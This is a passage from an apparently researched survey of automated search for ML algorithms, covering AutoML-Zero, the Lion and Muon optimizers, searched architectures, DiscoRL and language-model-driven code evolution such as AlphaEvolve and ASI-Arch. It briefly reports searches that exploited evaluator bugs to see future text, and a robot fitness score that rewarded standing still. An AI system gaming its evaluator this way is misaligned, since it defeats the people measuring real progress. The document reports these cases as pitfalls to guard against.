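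| | `s1 = dot(v7, v4)` | p = u · r |
| Learn | `v3 = heaviside(v6, 1.0)` | g, the on-off signal |
| | `s1 = s0 - s1` | e = y − p |
| | `s2 = s1 * s3` | η e |
| | `v2 = s2 * v3` | η e g, where the exact update of *u* needs η e r |
| | `v3 = v2 * v4` | η e (u ∘ g) |
| | `m0 = outer(v3, v0)` | η e (u ∘ g) xᵀ, the exact update of *W* |
| | `m1 = m1 + m0` | change *W* |
| | `v4 = v2 + v4` | change *u* by η e g |

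The first-layer update is exactly the gradient descent update. The program also changes *u* last, so the update of *W* correctly uses the old values of *u*.

The second-layer update is an approximation, because it uses the on-off signal *g* in place of the activations *r*. Suppose three hidden neurons have activations of 2, 0 and 0.5, and η e is 0.1. Gradient descent would change the three weights in *u* by 0.2, 0 and 0.05, whereas the evolved program changes them by 0.1, 0 and 0.1. The sizes are wrong, but each change has the right sign, so a small enough step still reduces the error.

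The approximation saves an instruction by using the vector v2 for both updates. The evolved program has eight instructions in Learn, while the exact version needs nine, the number the team had allowed. The approximation evidently did not hurt the score enough for selection to remove it. Real and colleagues describe a single experiment of this kind, so it is unclear how reliably the search finds backpropagation.

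### Starting from empty programs

In their other main experiment, the team gave the search much less help. Every program started with no instructions. Predict and Learn could each choose from 58 operations, and could grow to 21 and 45 instructions, respectively.

Each task was to tell apart two of the ten categories of real images in CIFAR-10. The categories make 45 pairs. The team used 36 for the search and kept nine for choosing among the resulting programs. To save computation, they condensed the 3,072 numbers in each image to between 8 and 256 by taking random weighted sums. Half of the processors worked on handwritten digits instead, which made the tasks more varied.

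According to Real and Liang, the first useful programs were linear classifiers with fixed weights. Gradient descent appeared later, in a flawed form that further mutations soon repaired. An intermediate program that Real and colleagues print still has such a flaw. It predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs and then adds (y − p/1.3)x to the weights, whereas gradient descent for this kind of classifier would add (y − p)x. Even a rough learning rule scores better than none, so evolution can select it and improve it through further mutations, while random search can't build on partial successes.

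In 13 of 20 runs, the best program did better on the nine pairs not used in the search than a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. The team then took the best program from all the runs, tuned its constants and tested it on full-size images. They gave the hand-designed baselines as much computing for tuning as they had used to find and tune the evolved program.

| Images, two categories at a time | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear classifier |
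|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| Shrunken ImageNet images | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

The lead on CIFAR-10 is much larger than the variation between seeds, which was 0.1 to 0.2 points. The evolved program also led on three image datasets that were not used in the search. However, the models it was compared with are weak. AmoebaNet-A is almost 97 percent accurate on the harder task of choosing among all ten CIFAR-10 categories. It relies on convolutions, which the AutoML-Zero search space could not express.

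The best program has a single weight matrix and no hidden layer, so it doesn't need backpropagation. Four features account for its accuracy. The team removed each one in turn, readjusted the constants, and measured how many points of accuracy the program lost.

- *Adding up the weights (4.11 points).* The program classifies new images with the sum of all the weight matrices it had during training. Engineers often average weights in a similar way, and for a choice between two categories the sum and the average give the same answers.
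- *Multiplying inputs together (1.46 points).* The program multiplies pairs of inputs and weights the products, so it can respond to combinations of pixels that a linear classifier can't detect.
- *Scaling the update (1.20 points).* The program divides each update by a measure of the input's size, so bright images don't cause larger changes than dark ones. The paper calls the result a unit vector, but in the printed code a larger error still causes a larger change.
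- *Adding noise (0.16 points).* The program adds random numbers to one copy of the input and subtracts them from another, which probably discourages memorizing.

The first feature depends on the order in which the functions run. Predict ends by loading the summed weights, and Learn restores the current ones. Learn never runs during validation, so the summed weights stay in place. Researchers had already published techniques like all four features, and Real and Liang wrote that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

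### Do the programs adapt to their tasks?

A known technique might appear in an evolved program by chance. To check, the team changed the training conditions and counted how often the same technique appeared. These runs started from the two-layer network from the restricted search, which saved computing time. Each condition had 30 runs and 30 control runs.

| Condition | Control | What evolved | Runs | Control runs |
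|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 passes through 800 examples | 100 passes | A learning rate that falls during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| 80 examples, 100 passes | 800 examples | Random noise added before the ReLU | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Ten categories | Two categories | A learning rate computed from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

A single instruction, `s2 = arctan(s2)`, lowers the learning rate. The arctangent of a small positive number is slightly smaller than the number, so the learning rate shrinks each time Learn runs. It starts at 0.37, falls to about 0.12 after 100 examples, and reaches 0.014 after all 8,000. Human engineers also lower the learning rate during training, so that large early steps make fast progress and small late steps let the weights converge.

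Adding noise makes sense when examples are scarce, because it makes them harder to memorize. People use a similar method called dropout. But noise appeared in only eight of the 30 runs, so the search often missed it or found another solution.

In the third adaptation, programs for ten categories derive their learning rate from the average weight. Real and colleagues write that they do not know why. The controls make it very unlikely that this was chance, so it is a clear case of selection repeatedly favoring a change that the researchers did not understand.

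### What the search cost

The main experiment used 10,000 CPU cores for five days, or 50,000 core-days. If all 20 runs were that size, they took a million core-days in total. The 180 adaptation runs used 1,000 cores each, which adds about 900,000 core-days if each also lasted five days. These figures aren't comparable with the GPU-days of architecture searches, because a GPU does far more arithmetic per day than a single CPU core.

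In a competition entry, Real and colleagues state that one experiment tested a trillion programs, 50 million times as many as an AmoebaNet run. That works out at about 230 programs a second on each core, well below the top speed of 10,000 a second.

Finding the programs took this much computing even with a carefully engineered search. The team added their improvements one at a time in a simplified version, which used only the operations of a two-layer network and 16 inputs per image. The table shows how often the best program in a run beat a plain neural network.

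| Search method | 10 cores | 100 cores | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aging evolution alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| + exchange of programs between cores | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| + detection of duplicates | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| + handwritten digits for half of the cores | 0% | 2% | 27% |
| + early stopping of poor programs | 0% | 10% | 53% |

Both the engineering and the computing power were necessary. Aging evolution alone never succeeded, even with 1,000 cores, and the full method never succeeded with ten cores. With 1,000 cores, adding the digits roughly doubled the success rate, even though the programs were judged on CIFAR-10 images. Training on digits alone never succeeded.

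### What people supplied

People set the overall form of the learning algorithm, and the search could not change it. They decided that a program would have separate functions for predicting and learning, that it would see each example before the correct answer, and that training would come before validation. They also fixed where the inputs and answers appear in memory, converted each prediction into a probability, and chose the tasks and the score. These decisions defined the problem of learning from labeled examples, and the search had to find a method for solving it.

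Programs in this form handled one example at a time, so they could not use batch normalization, a standard technique that compares examples within a group. They also had no loops and could not define functions, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. AutoML-Zero therefore still had Chalmers's problem of choosing an encoding, although its encoding could express far more than his.

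People also had to edit the programs after the search. Programs often computed a setting such as the learning rate from another quantity that happened to have a suitable value on the small tasks. One used the length of a vector, which changes with full-size images. Accuracy could then drop dramatically. Adjusting the constants didn't help, because the learning rate wasn't a constant. The researchers had to read the code, find the instruction responsible, and replace it with a constant they could tune. Real and colleagues describe this analysis as time-consuming.

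The researchers then had to work out how the programs functioned. They first used software to delete instructions that had no effect on the prediction. Next, they looked for pieces of code that had evolved in several separate runs, removed them to see whether accuracy fell, and inserted them into simpler programs to see whether it rose. In the best program, two of the six pieces they tested were unnecessary. They also deleted an instruction that took the sine of the error, which had made almost no difference because the sine of a small number is close to the number itself.

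The search improved programs without anyone needing to understand them, but people had to understand a program before they could use it on larger images. Scores on the small tasks were therefore a poor guide to which programs would work at full size without changes.

### Later searches from basic operations

Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to robots in *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, a project called AutoRobotics-Zero. They evolved programs to control a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep walking when one of its legs suddenly went limp. Each program received 37 sensor readings and set 12 motor angles, but it received no signal indicating when a leg had failed or which one.

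The new system removed one limit of AutoML-Zero by letting evolution create up to six extra functions, which a program could call under certain conditions. Only runs with these functions found a program that could handle the loss of any leg, and finding one took 20 repeats of the search.

The best evolved program had 608 parameters, while the two neural networks Kelly and colleagues compared it with had more than 2,500 and more than 9,000. One network could cope only with the loss of the back right leg, and the other fell whenever any leg failed. The evolved program never fell, though it had trouble moving forward without the front left leg. The researchers trained the networks by randomly changing their weights and stopped after a million trials for lack of time, so better training might narrow the gap.

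The researchers also had to correct the fitness score. They selected for both walking speed and time without a fall, but a robot can avoid falling by standing still, so they gave a score of zero to programs that stayed upright for a long time but hardly moved.

On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart while the physics changed, evolution produced a program with just 11 variables. Kelly and colleagues found that it was mathematically equivalent to a small recurrent network and also a generalization of the PID controller, a standard engineering tool. Evolved programs did better than a neural network with memory when the physics changed suddenly, but the best such network did at least as well when it changed gradually.

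AutoRobotics-Zero took the method from toy image tasks to a realistic simulator, but it evolved controllers, not new ways to train neural networks. Other searches relied more on existing methods. The search that led to Lion, an optimizer that Google researchers published in 2023, started from a human-designed optimizer and was given the gradients. Woehrle and colleagues' 2026 search for language networks started from basic operations, as AutoML-Zero did, but it searched only for architectures and trained the networks with gradient descent.

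## Do the designs found by search hold up in large models?

AutoML-Zero's best program could tell two kinds of picture apart, but it was no use for training large models. Three years later, several of the same Google researchers evolved Lion (EvoLved Sign Momentum), an optimizer meant for models that companies use. Lion offers the best test of whether an evolved design holds up at scale, because other groups have since compared it with rival optimizers on language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

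### How Lion differs from AdamW

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) started their search from AdamW, a version of Adam that also pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step (weight decay). AdamW was the standard optimizer then, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, still treats it as the reference.

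The table shows both rules for a single weight *w* with gradient *g*, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. It leaves out AdamW's small corrections for the first steps and for division by zero.

| Step | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Average the recent gradients | m ← 0.9m + 0.1g | c = 0.9m + 0.1g |
| Average their squares | v ← 0.999v + 0.001g² | |
| Change the weight | w ← w − η(m/√v + λw) | w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw) |
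| Update the memory | | m ← 0.99m + 0.01g |

AdamW divides the average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a weight whose gradients keep changing direction moves less than one whose gradients agree. Lion uses only the sign of the average gradient, so apart from weight decay, every weight moves up or down by exactly the learning rate η at each step.

Lion also uses two different averages, so one large gradient can reverse the direction of the next step while barely changing the stored average. Suppose the stored average *m* is 0.5 and the next gradient is −6. Then *c*, which sets the direction of the step, is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 6 = −0.15, so the weight moves up, although the earlier gradients had been pushing it down. Meanwhile, *m* only falls from 0.5 to 0.435.

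Lion's practical advantage is that it uses less memory than AdamW. It stores one extra number per weight, while AdamW stores two. By Ranganath's figures, these extra numbers take up about 4 gigabytes with Lion and 8 with AdamW for a model with a billion parameters.

### The search that found Lion

The search used aging evolution, as AutoML-Zero had, but it gave programs the gradients and started from a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. The mutations closely resembled AutoML-Zero's and drew on 45 mathematical functions. Each program trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU chip.

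A single search ran on 100 TPU chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Nearly nine in ten were equivalent to a program already tested, so the software scored only 20,000 to 30,000. Chen and colleagues ran five searches and then another round starting from the best program so far, using about 3,000 TPU-days in total.

Selection contributed to the result, since random search found nothing as good as AdamW among more than 2 million programs. A stricter control started from AdamW and mutated only its constants, with four times the compute, and evolution still beat it by a wide margin. The improvement on the small tasks therefore came from new program structure as well as better settings.

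To find out which programs worked outside those small tasks, the team tested promising ones on a task ten times larger, then tested those that beat the baseline on one a hundred times larger, and so on. Many failed. In a typical failure, fitness on the small task kept rising while performance on a larger one started to fall, which the team called meta-overfitting. This happened early in about half of 50 searches. Searches in which it happened late tended to produce better optimizers.

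Researchers then simplified the winning program by hand to produce Lion. Software had already removed the statements with no effect, leaving 12. One of these divided the average gradient by its own absolute value, which is a roundabout way of taking its sign. The researchers noticed this, deleted an arcsine and a clipping step that made no difference to quality, and merged two averaging steps. The evolved constants, 0.899 and 1.109, give a combined memory factor of 0.997. Rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, they give the 0.99 in the published rule, so the influence of old gradients fades about three times faster.

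### Google's own results

Chen and colleagues compared Lion with AdamW, or with Adafactor for the largest models. Adafactor is a relative of Adam that uses less memory. A vision transformer, or ViT, applies the transformer architecture to patches of an image.

| Model | Measure | AdamW or Adafactor | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | 76.34% | 76.45% |
| ViT-B/16, plain training | ImageNet accuracy | 75.48% | 77.44% |
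| ViT-B/16, heavily distorted images | ImageNet accuracy | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ViT-G/14, pre-trained on 3 billion images | ImageNet accuracy | 90.45% | 90.71% |
| Language model, 7.5 billion parameters | Average of 21 understanding tasks | 61.3 | 61.7 |

The headline savings were larger. Lion matched the older optimizers with up to five times less pre-training compute on a huge image collection, and with 2.3 times less for an image generator. Google also used it in the system that predicts clicks on search ads. Lion improved on two earlier optimizers from automated search, PowerSign and AddSign, which had done worse than AdamW on the same vision transformers.

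Some of the gains looked smaller in bigger models. On the image collection, Lion removed about 6 percent of the remaining errors for a model with 305 million parameters, 5 percent at 633 million, and just under 3 percent at 1.9 billion. The two largest models also had more training data and a different baseline, so size may not be the only reason. Results for language models were similar. On small public data sets, Lion trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW. For models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters and a large, clean data set, it made no difference to perplexity, although average scores on question-answering and other tasks rose a little. Chen and colleagues list this among Lion's limitations and regard perplexity as arguably the more reliable measure.

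### Lion in independent tests

A new optimizer can look better than an old one only because the old one was poorly tuned. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model made AdamW twice as fast. That matches the speedup claimed for several newer optimizers. The researchers therefore tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately, one setting at a time. The best settings differed a lot between optimizers, with a weight decay of about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

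When both optimizers were well tuned, Lion needed at most 5 percent more data than AdamW to reach the same loss, and sometimes slightly less data. Its disadvantage grew as model size increased from 130 to 520 million parameters.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* and reached a compatible result. Lion did poorly when each step used a small batch of text, probably because the sign of a noisy gradient is often wrong. Larger batches helped a lot, as Google had reported, and Lion beat AdamW in some runs with 124 million parameters. At 720 million parameters it fell behind again, even with a batch of a million *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read.

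The largest retest, in *PowerStep* (2026), was more favorable. On a model with 8 billion parameters, Lion came close to AdamW at a low learning rate but became unstable at the rate that suited AdamW.

For language models, the evidence for an accuracy gain is weak at any size, and the comparison becomes slightly less favorable as models grow. Lion does still save memory. The independent studies provide less evidence about images, where Google saw its largest gains, and none of these comparisons included a language model close to the size of today's best.

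### Muon, an optimizer designed by hand

Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and others published in 2024, has replaced AdamW in several large models. It works on a whole matrix of weights at once, whereas AdamW and Lion treat each weight separately.

Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where *U* and *V* contain directions and Σ lists how strongly the matrix acts along each of them. An average gradient is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon replaces it with UVᵀ, which has strength 1 in every direction, so rare directions also get a full-size update. Computing this exactly takes too long, so Muon applies the following formula five times, starting from a scaled copy *X* of the average gradient:

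X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Each round then changes every strength *s* to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, a direction that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.71, and one that starts at 0.01 ends at 0.70. The tenfold difference has almost disappeared, which is enough in practice.

In Wen and colleagues' tests, optimizers that work on matrices beat all those that treat each weight separately. But Muon's lead shrank as models grew, from 1.4 times AdamW's speed at 130 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, it no longer improved scores on practical tasks. Extrapolating from 16 runs, they predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

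Later results point the other way:

- According to *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), Muon needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than AdamW in models with up to 4 billion parameters.
- Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again saw a gain of about 10 percent at 1.2 billion parameters. When they held the overall size of each weight matrix fixed, the gain was 20 to 30 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way finished with a lower loss than one trained with AdamW, though they chose the settings for both by hand.
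- Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from the chipmaker Nvidia, found that Muon consistently beat AdamW in models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for any one token. AdamW got worse with very large batches and Muon did not.

Developers have adopted Muon for large models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train most parts of its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its next model uses a version of Muon that treats each attention head separately, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites two other Chinese models, GLM 5 and Kimi-K3, in support of that change. The leading American laboratories rarely publish their optimizers, so outsiders can't tell whether they use Muon, Lion or another optimizer.

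*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on very small models. Muon always did better when both were trained on the same amount of text, but AdamW did better on language when both were trained for the same time, because Muon's extra arithmetic took more than half of the running time. This overhead is much smaller in large models with efficient software.

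The search that produced Lion probably could not have found Muon, because its search space excluded the more promising family of optimizers that Muon belongs to. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their set of functions lacked what is needed to build advanced optimizers such as Shampoo, an earlier human design from the same family that also works on matrices. Khona and colleagues show that Shampoo's update becomes Muon's when Shampoo's running averages are switched off.

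### The theory of Lion came afterward

When Google published Lion, the team could only guess why it worked. They suggested that taking the sign of each update adds noise, which discourages memorizing. As evidence, they pointed to a vision transformer trained with Lion, which made more errors on its training images than one trained with AdamW but fewer on new images.

A mathematical account came within a year or so. According to *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025), a 2024 analysis showed that Lion minimizes the loss subject to a hidden constraint: no weight may be larger than 1/λ in absolute value. The bound itself follows from the update rule. One step turns *w* into

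(1 − ηλ)w − η × sign(c)

If |w| is at most 1/λ, its new magnitude is at most (1 − ηλ)/λ + η, which equals 1/λ, so the weight stays within that limit. If |w| is larger than 1/λ, the weight decay is stronger than the sign term, so the weight shrinks. For one of Google's vision transformers, λ was 10, which limited weights to a magnitude of 0.1. For the 7.5-billion-parameter language model, λ was 0.01 and the limit was 100, which was probably too high to matter.

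Proving that Lion converges was harder, because the loss can rise from one step to the next. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a combined measure of the weights and the stored average that always falls when the steps are small enough. Other researchers then derived a guaranteed rate of convergence, but it is slow: halving the remaining error can take 16 times as many steps.

*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) extends the proof for Lion to a family of optimizers, called Lion-K, that includes Muon. Muon's hidden constraint limits how strongly a weight matrix can act in any direction, rather than limiting each weight as Lion's does. The analysis of Lion, which a blind search had found, thus helped explain Muon, a better optimizer that people had designed.

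The theory identifies the problem Lion solves, but doesn't explain why the solutions worked so well on images. Lion's two averages were probably important. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with one, accuracy on a small vision transformer fell from 79.5 to 78.2 percent, below AdamW's 78.9. Sign-based optimizers were already decades old, so the two averages may be the search's main contribution.

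### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

Google's searches for language architectures also began with the best human design. In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le put the transformer into the first population and scored candidates on English-to-German translation. The winner added convolutions, parallel branches and *gated* units, in which one signal controls how much of another gets through. It matched the quality of a large transformer while using 37.6 percent fewer parameters. Its advantage was greatest at the smallest size tested, 7 million parameters.

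Retests were disappointing. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues, also at Google, tried dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one code base. Most did not help much, and the Evolved Transformer had a slightly higher pre-training loss than the original. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Yi Tay and colleagues found that the Evolved Transformer competed well with the original on practical tasks at the smallest sizes but lost ground as the models grew.

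Primer, which So and colleagues published in 2021, came from a search over lower-level operations, again starting from a transformer. Most of its benefit came from two simple changes. One squares the output of each ReLU, and the other adds a short convolution after the projections that feed attention. So and colleagues reported that Primer cut training compute by a factor of four at 500 million parameters. At 1.9 billion, it needed about a third of the transformer's compute to reach the same scores on practical tasks, and they expected the savings to grow with scale.

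Independent tests of the complete Primer design seem to be scarce, but one of its parts, the squared ReLU, is still in use. Nvidia uses it in several of its Nemotron language models, and Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) used it in one of the two model families they trained for *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*. Short convolutions have also become common in newer models that replace some of their attention layers, although it is hard to say how much of that is due to Primer.

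Most current language models use a different activation called SwiGLU, which combines a gated unit with a curve called Swish. The Evolved Transformer contained both ingredients, but language models got the combination from Noam Shazeer of Google, who tried several gated units by hand in 2020. Google had found Swish in 2017 in an automated search based partly on reinforcement learning, but people had already proposed the same curve. A few small parts survive from these searches, and search wasn't strictly necessary to find some of them.

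### What happened to searched image networks?

EfficientNet, which Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le of Google introduced in 2019, was the most successful image network to come from a search. Reinforcement learning, not evolution, found its small base network. Tan and Le then worked out how to enlarge it by increasing its depth, width and input image size together in fixed proportions. The largest version reached 84.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet, matching an enlarged AmoebaNet with 8.4 times as many parameters.

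EfficientNet's lead did not last. In 2021, *Revisiting ResNets*, by Irwan Bello, Barret Zoph and colleagues, updated the training and scaling of ResNet, a hand-designed network from 2015. It reported about the same accuracy as EfficientNet at 1.7 to 2.7 times the speed on Google's chips. EfficientNet does less arithmetic, but much of the running time goes into moving data. Vision transformers, also designed by hand, then took over at the largest sizes. Developers still use EfficientNets where computing power is limited.

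### DiscoRL: automated discovery without evolution

*Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), reports a better result from a different kind of search. It describes DiscoRL, a learned rule for training agents that play games. People usually write the formula that turns an agent's experience into changes in its weights, but DiscoRL uses a second neural network, the *meta-network*, instead. The meta-network takes a stretch of the agent's play as input and produces targets, and the agent adjusts its actions and predictions toward them.

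The discovery program improves the meta-network by gradient descent. If φ stands for the meta-network's weights, θ for the agent's weights after some updates, and *J* for the agent's score, the chain rule gives

effect of φ on J = (effect of φ on θ) × (effect of θ on J)

The program computes this *meta-gradient* by working backward through the agent's learning. Many agents learn at the same time in different games, all using the same rule. The program doesn't mutate copies of that rule and select among them, so DiscoRL is automated discovery but not evolution. The meta-gradient gives a useful direction for every weight in the rule at once, which is more information than it would get by testing whether one random mutation helped.

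The rule beat every published competitor on the 57 Atari games used to discover it. It also outperformed established rules on a separate set of games that weren't used in its discovery, and a version discovered in a more varied set of environments was even more general. The best rule emerged after about 600 million steps of play per game, roughly as much as three ordinary Atari experiments. But the agents trained with it were small compared with modern language models, so the result doesn't show that the rule would improve those models.

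Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, explain that meta-gradients are biased because programs usually work backward through only a short stretch of learning to keep the calculation stable. They cite work in which evolution often found better rules than meta-gradients did for Learned Policy Gradient, a forerunner of DiscoRL. Evolution adjusted the weights of a neural network in that work, so people can't read the resulting rule as they can read Lion's few lines. Evolving readable programs, as the Lion search did, would mean testing tens of thousands of candidates, and in reinforcement learning each test requires a long simulation.

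### Why a small test can pick the wrong design

For Lion, the final tasks were more than 10,000 times larger than the proxy. With a gap that large, a design that ranks well on the proxy can rank lower on the final tasks, even if every measurement is accurate.

Suppose that *N* is a model's size in units of 10 million parameters and that two designs have these losses:

- design A: 2 + N^(−0.30)
- design B: 2 + 0.9 × N^(−0.25)

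With 10 million parameters, design A has a loss of 3.00 and design B has 2.90, so a search at that size picks B. Their loss curves cross at about 80 million parameters, and at 10 billion A has the lower loss, 2.13 compared with 2.16 for B. The search on small models has therefore discarded the design that works better in large ones, and running it for longer would only make this error more likely.

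Volkova and colleagues found that extrapolating from several model sizes is unreliable when each optimizer has its own fitted curve. When they fitted curves of this general shape to models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, very different constants fitted the same measurements almost equally well. For AdamW, one constant came out as 4,966 with an uncertainty of 4,612. Their predictions were steadier when all optimizers shared the same exponents and differed only in how efficiently they used parameters and data. Wen and colleagues' forecast that Muon would lose at 7 billion parameters relied on separate curves, which may be why later experiments haven't confirmed it.

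The best learning rate changes with model size, so a design may fail at full size only because it was run with settings chosen for a smaller model. Short training runs are also misleading. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers changed several times as the learning rate fell toward the end of training, and that the best optimizer also depended on how much data each model received.

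The remedy used for Lion, testing survivors on ever larger tasks, can reject a design that works only on small models, but it can't recover one the search has already discarded for looking mediocre on them. Muon's developers faced the same problem and had to add weight decay before Muon worked well in larger models. People can, however, ask why a method fails at scale and change it accordingly. Wen and colleagues arrived at their fixed-size matrices this way, starting from a theory of what weight decay does during training.

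### The advances that search did not make

The transformer is the clearest case. Eight researchers at Google published it in 2017, the year architecture search became popular, and they built it from attention, which people had developed for translation three years earlier. People also invented Adam, normalization layers, the skip connections that make very deep networks trainable, and the diffusion method behind most image generators.

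The searches behind Lion, the Evolved Transformer and Primer started from these inventions. Their improvements were real on the tasks where Google measured them, but modest compared with the gains from the inventions, and most shrank or disappeared in later tests.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to evolutionary search. Thousands of researchers have worked on architectures and optimizers for decades, and most of their ideas failed too. Researchers have run only a handful of large evolutionary searches for such designs, most of them at one company and in search spaces kept narrow to limit the compute needed.

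## What changes when a language model proposes the changes?

The searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion changed programs at random, and most of the changes achieved nothing. People had also decided in advance which changes were possible. A large language model can propose the changes instead. It has learned from a great deal of code and research, so it can write changes that a programmer might try, using operations that nobody listed.

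### How a language model fits into the loop

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) describe the general method, which they call code evolution. A typical system works as follows.

1. People supply a description of the task, a starting program, and an evaluator, which is a second program that runs a candidate and returns a score.
2. The search software picks some earlier programs, favoring high scores but also variety, and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
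3. The language model writes a new program or edits an old one.
4. The evaluator scores the result, the software stores it, and the process returns to step 2.

A common test problem is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each candidate is a program that outputs the position and radius of every circle. The evaluator checks for overlaps and adds the radii. A simple first attempt might place 25 equal circles in a grid and a small one in a gap, which scores 2.541. Given that program and its score, a language model might add an optimizer that shifts the circles around. The best programs score about 2.636.

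Selection still works as it did in AmoebaNet's search. The language model replaces random mutation, and sometimes crossover, since a prompt can contain several parents.

### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. This made the operation 23 percent faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1 percent. These figures imply that the operation took up only about 5 percent of training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that.

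AlphaEvolve also suggested a circuit change that Google adopted for one of its TPU chips after checking that the circuit still worked correctly. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models.

These gains avoid the proxy problem that weakened Lion's results. Splitting a multiplication differently doesn't change the answer, apart from rounding, so the evaluator can time each candidate on the actual operation. Testing whether a new architecture learns better is much harder, because someone has to train a model with it.

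### ASI-Arch: 1,773 experiments on attention

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) took on that harder problem in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, using a system called ASI-Arch. They first posted the paper in July 2025, under a title that compared the work to the victory of the Go program AlphaGo, and have since revised the paper.

ASI-Arch searched for better forms of *linear attention*. In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size, a matrix *S*. Each token produces a key *k*, which works like an address, and a value *v* to store there. The starting point was DeltaNet, a human design that updates its memory by

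S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Here *Sk* is what the memory returns for the key, and β sets the size of the correction. For a key of length 1, if the memory returns 3, the value is 5 and β is 0.5, the memory will return 4 the next time. This is the delta rule that Chalmers's search rediscovered in 1990, applied here at every token.

An experiment in ASI-Arch went roughly like this:

1. The software picked a parent from the ten best architectures so far and four more examples from those ranked 11 to 50. It added three notes from a knowledge base that the researchers had distilled from about 100 papers on linear attention.
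2. A language model wrote the code for a new attention layer and a motivation for it. Further prompts checked that the idea was new and that the layer could not see future text.
3. The software trained a small model containing the new layer. If the code crashed, a language model tried to repair it using the error message.
4. A language model compared the results with those of related architectures and wrote an analysis for use in later prompts.

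The fitness score was

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement in test scores) + judge's rating]

The function σ flattens out, so very large improvements add little extra fitness. The judge was another language model, which rated each design between 0 and 1 for qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance. This rating made up a third of the fitness, and its influence grew after about 900 experiments, when the other two terms had begun to level off.

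The software discarded any model whose loss was more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, since a bug had probably let such a model see the text it was supposed to predict. Woehrle and colleagues' search had exploited bugs of that kind.

| Stage | Parameters | Training text | Architectures trained | Architectures that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 |
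| First check | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | about 150 | 105 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 | |

The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 830 GPU-days, and the search accounted for half of that. Each candidate took five to six GPU-hours, compared with 3.8 for AmoebaNet, which ran on older processors. The search still used fewer GPU-hours than AmoebaNet's because it tested one-eleventh as many candidates.

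Three quarters of the candidates beat DeltaNet at the first stage. After the early experiments, most parents already beat DeltaNet, so a candidate could beat it without improving on its parent.

### How large were ASI-Arch's gains?

Xu and colleagues count 105 architectures as improvements based on results at 340 million parameters, after training on only about three tokens per parameter. Such short training favors designs that learn quickly. The final evaluation, which is more informative, used eight tests that had also guided the search and six new ones.

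| Model | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
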